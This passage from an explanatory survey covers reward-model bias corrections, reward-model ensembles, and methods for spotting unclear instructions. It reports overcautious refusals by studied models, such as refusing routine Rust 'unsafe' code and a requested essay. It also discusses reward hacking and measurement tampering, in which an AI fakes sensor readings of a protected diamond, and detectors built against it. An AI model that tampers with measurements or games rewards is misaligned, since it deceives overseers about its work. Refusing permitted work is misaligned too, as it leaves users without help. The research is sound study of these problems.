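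The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with a reward that penalised length:

new reward = original reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

A token is a word or part of a word. The parameter λ now sets the strength of the length penalty, and the experiment included four training runs for each of three values of λ.

| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
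|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but accuracy on open-ended questions dropped by 15 percentage points. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the correction worked. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, which points to the penalty as the cause.

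Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages hedging, because expressing doubt takes extra words, and that reward models already give higher scores to confident answers. This plausibly explains the rise in confidence. The larger fall in accuracy could have another cause, such as having fewer words in which to work through a question, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

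Correlated biases do not always replace each other in this way. Eight language models wrote 14,375 answers to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be at fault. Answers that took the user's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. The trained model showed no significant change in how often it gave in to the user, even though this correlation suggests that a length penalty could increase flattery.

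### Why a fixed test set can miss the substitution

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on answers collected in advance. A language model trained with that reward model may write very different answers, and the correction may affect those differently. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a fixed test set can give exactly the same results whether the correction works, works but strengthens another bias, replaces one harmful bias with another, or removes something useful. This holds even if the testers know the true quality of every answer in the set. In their proof, the four cases differ only in the language model that training starts from.

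Their test of an existing correction for length shows how this can happen. Across all the answers in a test set, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But when the researchers compared answers to the same prompt, all four of the newest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them this new bias was stronger than the original. The comparison within a prompt is the one that matters in training, because a language model gains reward by choosing between answers to the same prompt.

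The remedy is to train a language model with the corrected reward, or use the reward to choose among many of its answers, and then measure both the real quality of the results and other traits, such as length, confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published methods that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with all this evidence. Even a full check covers only the traits that someone thought to measure. A similar problem appears in the theorem about incomplete lists of groups, where correcting a known shortcut can make an unlisted one worse.

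### Do several reward models catch the problem?

Disagreement between reward models could reveal a shortcut that nobody has listed. If one model rewards padding and another does not, they will score a padded answer differently. A developer can then discount that answer's reward during training or ask a person to judge it.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of combining scores from several reward models: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. The table shows all three in a made-up example with five reward models and a multiple of 1.

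| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Padded, and one model scores it low | 3, 3, 3, 3, −1 | 2.2 | −1 | −0.36 |
| Padded, and all models score it high | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The average favours the padded answer even when one reward model gives it a low score. The two cautious rules reject it in that case, but they also accept it when all five models overrate it. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking, though they trained on artificial preferences rather than human ones. They also note that using the lowest score works only if at least one reward model does not overestimate the answer.

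Results on human preference data were more mixed. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of a language model from different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. These reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. At the largest size, accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs chose the best of 16 new answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Their rankings diverged further as RLHF changed the language model's answers. Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy agreed more, so they were less useful for checking one another.

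Combining scores requires care because the Bradley–Terry loss lets each reward model add a different constant to its scores for each prompt. The lowest score could then come from the model with the lowest constant rather than one that detected a flaw in the response. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this with a small penalty that kept the sum of the two scores in each training pair close to zero.

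Ensembles improved the results. When a single reward model chose the best of several summaries, its choice beat a summary from the original language model 85.3% of the time on average. This rose to 87.3% for ensembles of five reward models trained from the same pretrained copy and 90% for ensembles of five trained from different copies. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged the summaries, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' biases. A separate language model, used as a judge, detected more reward hacking after RLHF. Averaging the ensemble's scores usually worked about as well as any other way of combining them, and taking the lowest score was generally worse.

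### Mistakes that every reward model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for ways in which the trained language models' answers had changed for the worse. They found several that an ensemble from different pretraining runs did not prevent:

- **Lists.** The share of an assistant's answers that contained a list rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%.
- **Length and copying.** Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the longest sequence of characters they shared with the original post also doubled.
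- **Missing detail.** Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

The preference data contained only slight signs of a preference for length and copying, and lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. Yet the reward models in each ensemble tended to score these traits highly, so disagreement between them did not expose the problem. The researchers suggest that RLHF produced answers very unlike the training data, and that all the reward models made the same mistake on them. Similarly, two image classifiers that both rely on the background can make the same mistake without disagreeing.

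More recent theory explains why a larger ensemble would not help. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that training on the average of n independently trained reward models approaches training on the average score that their training procedure would produce, with the difference shrinking in proportion to 1/√n. The result approaches training on the true reward if the procedure is unbiased, but if the procedure overrates lists, the averaged reward will still overrate them however many models are added.

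Suppose each reward model scores lists half a point too high and also makes random errors with a standard deviation of one point. Averaging 25 models reduces the random error to 0.2 points and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.1, but lists still get the extra half point. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test ensembles experimentally. Eisenstein and colleagues did, so their evidence is more direct, although their reward models had at most three billion parameters and came from a single family.

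The members of those ensembles learned from the same preference data, differed only in their random seeds, and were not trained to disagree. Diversification might find more varied reward models, especially because padded or heavily formatted answers are easy to produce as unlabelled target data. It could also produce reward models that disagree for irrelevant reasons, as it did with images.

### Separating good outcomes from good measurements

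The closest test of diversification on a training signal involves *measurement tampering*, in which an AI makes the measurements of its work look good without doing the work. Suppose an AI has to protect a diamond, and cameras report whether the diamond is still there. The AI could let a thief take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the cameras. If the AI's reward were based on the cameras' reports, it would get the same reward as for protecting the diamond.

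The aim is to distinguish "it went well" from "the sensors indicate that it went well". The source data contain only trusted cases, in which the sensors are always right, so the two are completely correlated. The target data are harder cases in which the AI may have tampered with the sensors. A detector has to tell real successes from fake ones without labels for which are real.

Daniels and colleagues adapted ACE, the method that makes two heads disagree on a chosen share of the target data, to this problem. The AI never tampers when the outcome is good, so the two concepts can differ only when the sensors report success but the outcome was bad. The researchers therefore trained one head to answer "yes" and the other "no" on the selected cases, and never the reverse. This also identifies which head to use without anyone having to label a doubtful case, because the head that answers "no"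 is the one meant to track the outcome.

They tested ACE with small language models on two datasets, Diamond in a Vault and Generated Stories, and averaged the results over eight runs. The best existing method, which looks for evidence of tampering, reached an AUC of 0.985 on the first and 0.961 on the second. ACE came within one percentage point of that method on Diamond in a Vault. On Generated Stories, it did worse than that method but still much better than the simpler baselines. DivDis, the method that makes the heads' answers statistically independent, also beat those baselines but did worse than ACE on both datasets.

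ACE used less information than the best method. Each case had several sensors, but ACE used only whether all of them reported success, and it ignored the sensor readings in the untrusted cases. Tampering that fools only some of the sensors leaves a trace that other methods can use. Daniels and colleagues suggest that ACE could be more useful when an AI is skilled enough never to leave such traces, but they did not test this.

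The experiment may have made ACE's task easier than it would be in practice, because about 10% of the untrusted cases were fake successes, matching the bound of 0.1 that the researchers gave ACE. A developer would not normally know this share, and if an AI rarely tampered, the share could fall well below the bound. ACE would then train its heads to disagree about real successes. The untrusted cases were also generally harder than the trusted ones, so the heads could have learned to disagree about difficulty instead of tampering. The high AUC suggests this was not a serious problem on Diamond in a Vault, but it may have contributed to the weaker result on Generated Stories.

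## What does disagreement between language models say about unclear instructions?

Two language models can answer the same request differently even if neither has learned a shortcut. If a user asks for a program that removes duplicate numbers from a list, one model may keep a single copy of each repeated number and another may delete every copy, because the wording permits both readings. If a user asks for a thrilling story, with no moral lesson, about two 14-year-old shoplifters, the request is clear, but one company may want its model to write it and another may want its model to refuse. A model could also refuse because it learned a shortcut, such as reacting to the word "shoplifting" whatever the request.

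These causes need different remedies, and a few comparisons help to tell them apart.

| Possible cause | Comparison | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The request permits several readings | Rewrite the request so that it permits only one | The models now agree |
| The makers chose different policies | Compare models from one maker with models from others | Models agree within each company but not between companies |
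| One model uses a shortcut | Change a surface feature, such as a word, and keep the meaning | That model's answer changes |

Companies write documents, called *model specifications* or constitutions, that describe how their models should behave, and use them in training. These documents can be unclear too. If models trained on the same document disagree about a clear request, the disagreement is less likely to come from a deliberate difference in policy. The document may be ambiguous, or some of the models may not have learned what it requires.

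### Stress-testing a specification

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used this comparison to look for faults in OpenAI's Model Spec, which they describe as the only detailed specification then public. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, a language model wrote a request in which the two values conflict, then two more versions in which the user clearly leans towards one of them. This produced over 410,000 usable requests, including about 300,000 that differed enough to draw different behaviour from the models.

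Twelve models answered: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described seven possible ways to respond, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and then matched every answer to one of them. The disagreement on a request is

D = the larger of SD(scores on value 1) and SD(scores on value 2)

where SD is the standard deviation across models. Zhang and colleagues counted a request as high-disagreement if D was at least 1.5. At that level, at least two models must be three or more points apart, for example one neutral and one strongly in favour. More than 70,000 requests showed substantial disagreement across most of the models. The idea resembles query by committee, except that the label requested is a clearer rule.

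The researchers then checked whether the five OpenAI models' answers complied with the specification. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each received the whole specification and judged every answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. The researchers flagged an answer if at least two judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table shows the results as percentages for 1,000 requests of each kind.

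| Verdict on the five answers | Random requests | High disagreement among all 12 models | High disagreement among the OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None flagged | 76.1 | 39.3 | 17.9 |
| Some flagged | 22.8 | 57.1 | 77.0 |
| All flagged | 1.1 | 3.6 | 5.1 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the last row. When models answer differently, at least one is more likely to give an acceptable answer, so if all five fail, the specification may allow no acceptable answer. In some of these cases, they found that refusing broke the principle of assuming good intentions, while helping broke a safety rule. The rise from 1.1% to 5.1% supports their view that disagreement points to faults in the specification, although the requests that divide models may also be harder.

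In 77% of the cases (the middle row), the judges accepted at least one answer and flagged at least one other. The specification, as the judges read it, did distinguish between these answers, so most of the disagreement may instead have arisen because some models failed to follow it. The specification can also have gaps in first-row cases. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer forms of protection. The judges passed all the answers because nothing in the specification ranked the more helpful refusals above the others.

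Agreement between models can also hide a problem. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a violation of the specification, under which models should present views from across the spectrum of opinion.

### One request, two verdicts

Another user, whose family's beliefs conflicted with evolution and climate change, asked for a homeschool science curriculum that avoided both topics but still prepared the children for college. An OpenAI model supplied a detailed outline that left both out.

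As a judge, o3 found the answer compliant because the request was permissible and the outline contained no false statements. Claude 4 Sonnet found it non-compliant because the specification calls for factual accuracy and the outline deliberately left out two well-established theories. The judges agreed on what the answer contained but disagreed on whether leaving out a true and important fact at the user's request counts as inaccuracy. OpenAI could settle this by adding one sentence and an example to the specification, and a second round of judging would show whether the addition had resolved the disagreement.

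Such splits were common. On average, two judges gave the same verdict on 72.3% of answers. Since they flagged about 40% of answers, two judges who flagged that share at random would agree 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the time. *Kappa* measures how much of the possible improvement on chance the judges achieved:

kappa = (0.723 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

A kappa of 0.42 indicates moderate agreement, where 1 would be perfect. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the answers, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%.

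This makes the finding about violations less certain. All five models were counted as breaking their specification if, for each answer, at least two of three language-model judges saw a problem or could not decide. This happened for 9.7% of the requests with the most disagreement and 0.7% of those with the least. The first figure rose to 49.4% if one objecting judge was enough, so the trend is better established than any particular rate.

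The same disagreements between the judges support the claim that the document is ambiguous, since Zhang and colleagues checked them and traced most to different interpretations rather than oversights. But a judge's training can also affect its judgments. Two of the three judges came from companies other than OpenAI, and the third, o3, was judging its own answers and those of other OpenAI models.

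### Policies, filters and words

Models from the same company tended to express some of the same values. In high-disagreement cases, Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini models expressed emotional depth, and OpenAI's models expressed efficiency. Differences in company policy or training data could explain this. For other values, such as business effectiveness, models from the same company differed widely.

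Even two models from the same company may operate under different policies. Claude 4 Opus refused a request for a study plan in synthetic biology. Zhang and colleagues attribute the refusal to a separate filter that Anthropic deployed with the model to block biological risks, so rewriting the specification would not have changed the outcome.

Another case looks more like a shortcut. A user asked for code using "unsafe" types in Rust, a programming language where the word marks code exempt from some automatic checks. The request was routine, but the larger models refused it while smaller versions complied. The larger models may have reacted to the word instead of its meaning. Asking for the same code without the word would test this directly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that heavier safety training caused the refusals.

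A difference between two models can also be less firm than it looks. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values, and let them answer "equal" or "depends". The models gave one of these two answers in 48% to 100% of the comparisons. A forced choice would have made many of them appear to hold preferences they barely had. This problem affects Zhang and colleagues' scores less, because their models wrote free answers that could score in the middle of the scale. However, the requests still pushed the models to take a side.

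### Several programs for one request

With a single request, the aim is to find out what this user meant, and computer programs are a convenient test because a developer can run them and compare the results. Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, turned this into a procedure:

1. A language model writes some test inputs for the requested program, and simple changes to these produce many more.
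2. The model writes several programs for the same request.
3. If the programs give different outputs on any input, the request counts as unclear.
4. The model compares the conflicting programs and writes a question for the user, then writes a final program using the reply.

For the duplicates request, both readings give the same output on the list 1, 2, 3, so that list can't show which reading the user meant. The list 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 is a mismatched input because one reading returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the other returns 1, 3, 5. In a test with ten human participants, clarifying questions of this kind raised the share of tasks GPT-4 solved from 71.0% to 80.8%.

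The duplicates example comes from *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, in which Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) rewrote 1,304 programming tasks to make them ambiguous. On one set of tasks, 14.1% of pairs of GPT-4's programs behaved differently when the request was clear, compared with 28.3% when it was ambiguous. Comparing programs from several models was less informative. On another set, 51.0% of pairs from a group of five models conflicted when the request was clear, compared with 57.3% when it was ambiguous. Models make different mistakes, so a developer who asked a question after every conflict would often ask about requests that were already clear.

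Asking a model directly whether a request is unclear was no better. Claude 3.5 caught 97% of requests with an ambiguous word, but only 51% of the requests it flagged were ambiguous. With equal numbers of clear and ambiguous requests, flagging every request would be right 50% of the time. The models in this study date from 2023 to early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

The method extends beyond code. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) had a language model translate each of 64 requirements for a dialysis machine into formal logic five times. A solver then searched for situations where the translations conflicted. Two requirements set limits for detecting air at blood flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", and the translations disagreed at exactly 200 mL/min. After a round of clarification, all the translations agreed. That makes the text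 consistent, but only someone who knows the machine can say which limit should apply at 200 mL/min.

### When every program shares the wrong reading

Comparing a model's answers doesn't reveal an unclear instruction if the model always chooses the same reading. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* describes a function that returns the largest value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote code that returned the largest number of any kind, but the hidden tests required the largest whole number. In one set of tasks, ten programs from the same model agreed on a wrong behaviour 10% to 16% of the time with the original descriptions and 23% to 55% of the time with deliberately unclear versions.

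Generating more programs helps only if the intended reading sometimes appears. If each program has a 5% chance of following that reading, there is a 60% chance that none of ten programs will follow it. A developer needs about 300 programs per task to have a 95% chance of seeing a reading that appears 1% of the time. Generating that many for 378 short tasks would have cost over $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $13 for ten programs per task.

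Asking the user questions can even make agreement on a wrong reading more common. In a simulation with GPT-4.1 mini, a second language model that knew the intended program played the user. The share of ambiguous tasks on which all the programs agreed and were wrong rose from 23.0% before any questions to 37.3% after one question and 48.7% at the end. Accuracy also rose, from 36.4% to 51.3%. The final figures add up to 100%, so the programs agreed on every task by the end. The questions concerned only the differences between the model's own programs. If two wrong programs differed in how they treated an empty list, the user's reply settled that detail but did not correct the main misunderstanding.

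In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (October 2026), Mitsui proposed creating the disagreement deliberately. A model first identifies a point the instructions leave open, such as whether "the n-th term" counts from zero or one. It then writes two throwaway programs that differ only on that point and searches for an input on which they give different results. The user chooses between the results, and the developer keeps the input and the chosen result as a test, which Mitsui calls a *decision pin*.

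Mitsui deliberately left one point open in each of 40 tasks and wrote two reference programs for each task that differed only on that point. Both models tested found an input that made the two programs behave differently for 92.5% of the tasks. The resulting pins recorded the intended decision for 85% of tasks with one model and 90% with the other. Ordinary tests are a poor substitute, because 42.7% of the 600 test suites that models wrote for these tasks contained no test that would have revealed which reading a program implemented.

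The method still depends on the model identifying the right ambiguity. When Mitsui asked a model to review ten requests for ambiguities, three times each, it found the planted ambiguity every time. But it listed a median of seven points per review, and only 17.3% of the points listed concerned the planted ambiguity. The other points may also have been unclear, but few people would answer seven questions about a short function.

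### Missing specification or missing knowledge

Before a model asks the user a question, it helps to know whether the user can supply the missing information. Someone who asks "Who won the race?" can say which race they meant, but they can't help if the model can identify the race and lacks the result, or if the race has not yet taken place.

In November 2026, Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, divided a group of models' uncertainty into three parts:

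total = average H(q_zm) + average KL(q_zm, q_m) + average KL(q_m, q)

q_zm is the set of probabilities that model m gives to the possible answers when the request has a definite reading z. q_m is the average of q_zm over the readings, and q is the average of q_m over the models. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty, and KL measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term is the randomness that remains when the reading is known. The second is *specification uncertainty*, which comes from not knowing the reading. The third comes from the models' lack of knowledge.

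A small example has two models, two possible races and two possible winners, Ann and Ben. The total uncertainty is one bit in every row, so disagreement between answers to the original question would look the same in each row.

| What the models answer | Randomness | Missing specification | Missing knowledge | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say Ann won the first race and Ben the second | 0 | 1 | 0 | Ask which race |
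| One says Ann won both, the other says Ben won both | 0 | 0 | 1 | Look it up or use a better model |
| Both give Ann and Ben a 50% chance in either race | 1 | 0 | 0 | Decline to name a winner |

To estimate the parts, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Luna write five possible clarifications of each question, and four smaller models answered every version. They then measured how well each part separated incomplete questions from complete ones. One test used questions about passages, half of which had the key information deleted. Specification uncertainty had an AUC of 0.787 on this test, while the other two parts had AUCs of 0.540 and 0.523, close to guessing. On general-knowledge questions with several possible meanings, the AUC for specification uncertainty was only 0.602.

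The benefit over simpler methods varied. Total uncertainty about the original question, without clarifications, had an AUC of 0.780 on the passages, almost the same as specification uncertainty, but 0.500 on the general-knowledge questions, which is no better than chance. The specification uncertainty estimate also relies on one model to generate possible meanings of the question. If none of the five clarifications matches what the user meant, the models may still agree on every version and produce a low estimate, as with the programs that were all based on the same wrong reading.

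### Which questions are worth asking

A request for a picture of a family at breakfast leaves hundreds of details open. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the kind of wood in the table matters more than the food. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, use this example to introduce a standard formula from decision theory:

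value of a question = expected value of the best result after the answer − expected value of the best result now

Disagreement between models gives some indication of how likely each reading of a request is, but not of how much the user cares which one the model follows. The value of asking the user which one they meant depends on both. Suppose a request has two readings, and the right result is worth 1 to the user and the wrong one 0. If the readings are equally likely, a guess is worth 0.5 on average and a correct answer from the user raises this to 1, so asking is worth 0.5. If one reading is 95% likely, asking is worth only 0.05. It is also worth 0.05 if the readings are equally likely but the user would value the wrong result at 0.9.

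M R and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to predict which questions would matter. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between one and 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as a short request. The model questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, then wrote its own description. It was rewarded according to the share of hidden details it recovered. When allowed one question per hidden detail, the trained model recovered 78.2%, compared with 27.7% for the original model. Without questions, both recovered about 14%, so the improvement came from asking better questions.

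They then tested it on 76 people over 456 rounds. In each round, a participant saw a photograph, wrote a request for a similar picture and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. Participants answered an average of 2.81 questions per round with the trained model and 4.90 with the original. With the trained model, the pictures were closer to the photographs and rounds were shorter, at 440 seconds against 534. But its questions were about 21 words longer, and the average conversation was 267 words, compared with 195 for the original. Software measured how close the pictures were, so the study does not show that participants were more satisfied.

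Deciding when to stop asking questions was harder for the model. When it could choose how many to ask simulated users, it usually asked too few and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the hidden details.

### When to assume instead of asking

*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, a Microsoft study by Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (November 2026), counted models' mistakes in both asking and assuming. The simulated user had a short list of preferences that settled what a request meant. For "How many goals did Ronaldo score?", the list might specify the Brazilian player instead of the Portuguese one. The user corrected wrong assumptions and answered relevant questions, but told the model to use its best judgment when a question concerned something not on the list.

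The table compares three ways of instructing GPT-5.4. The first three columns of figures show the average number of faults per conversation on general-knowledge questions. Irrelevant questions are weighted more heavily late in a conversation. The last three columns show the percentage of requests handled without any of these faults.

| Instruction | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Faultless: general knowledge | Faultless: database queries | Faultless: charts |
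|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8 | 36.0 | 19.9 |
| Ask if the request is unclear | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6 | 17.4 | 29.6 |
| Detailed advice on when to ask (DisPO) | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5 | 44.8 | 32.0 |

When not told to ask clarifying questions, GPT-5.4 usually answered at once and waited for a correction. Telling it to ask cut wrong assumptions by two thirds on general-knowledge questions, but it then asked about things the user had already settled, and conversations grew from 1.9 turns to 4.2. Always asking worked better for charts, where the data tables limited what a request could mean.

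The researchers wrote the DisPO instructions by having an AI coding assistant review 600 conversations, find recurring mistakes and revise the advice. Those conversations came from the same three collections of tasks, so the advice may work less well on other tasks. Even with the advice, more than half of the requests led to at least one fault. GPT-5.4 eventually solved about the same share of tasks with or without the advice, because the simulated user kept correcting it. A real user might have given up or failed to notice the wrong assumption.

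To compare how well models ask for missing information, researchers need requests with known gaps. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) has 419 programming tasks from which people deleted a small piece of information, and it lists the question a model should ask about each gap, along with the correct answer. According to Mitsui, its results show that the models that write the best code are not always the best at clarifying, and that performance drops sharply when a task has more gaps.

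### Users who have not decided

In all of these tests, the user already knew the answer. M R and colleagues' participants could look at the target photograph throughout, and Dutta and colleagues' simulated user had a fixed list. M R and colleagues acknowledge that people often have uncertain or changing preferences, and sometimes want the assistant to decide. A question can then push someone into a choice they do not care about, which the model may treat as a firm requirement.

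Decision pins show two concrete results, which suits such users better than an abstract question. Mitsui treats both readings as acceptable until a person picks one. But a choice that seemed right for one example may not suit others. In Mitsui's tests, models given a decision as a written rule sometimes applied it more widely or narrowly than intended, and one rule silently reversed an earlier decision by the user. Neither model identified the conflict in five attempts when asked to compare the two rules, but running the program again on the earlier pin's input revealed it immediately.
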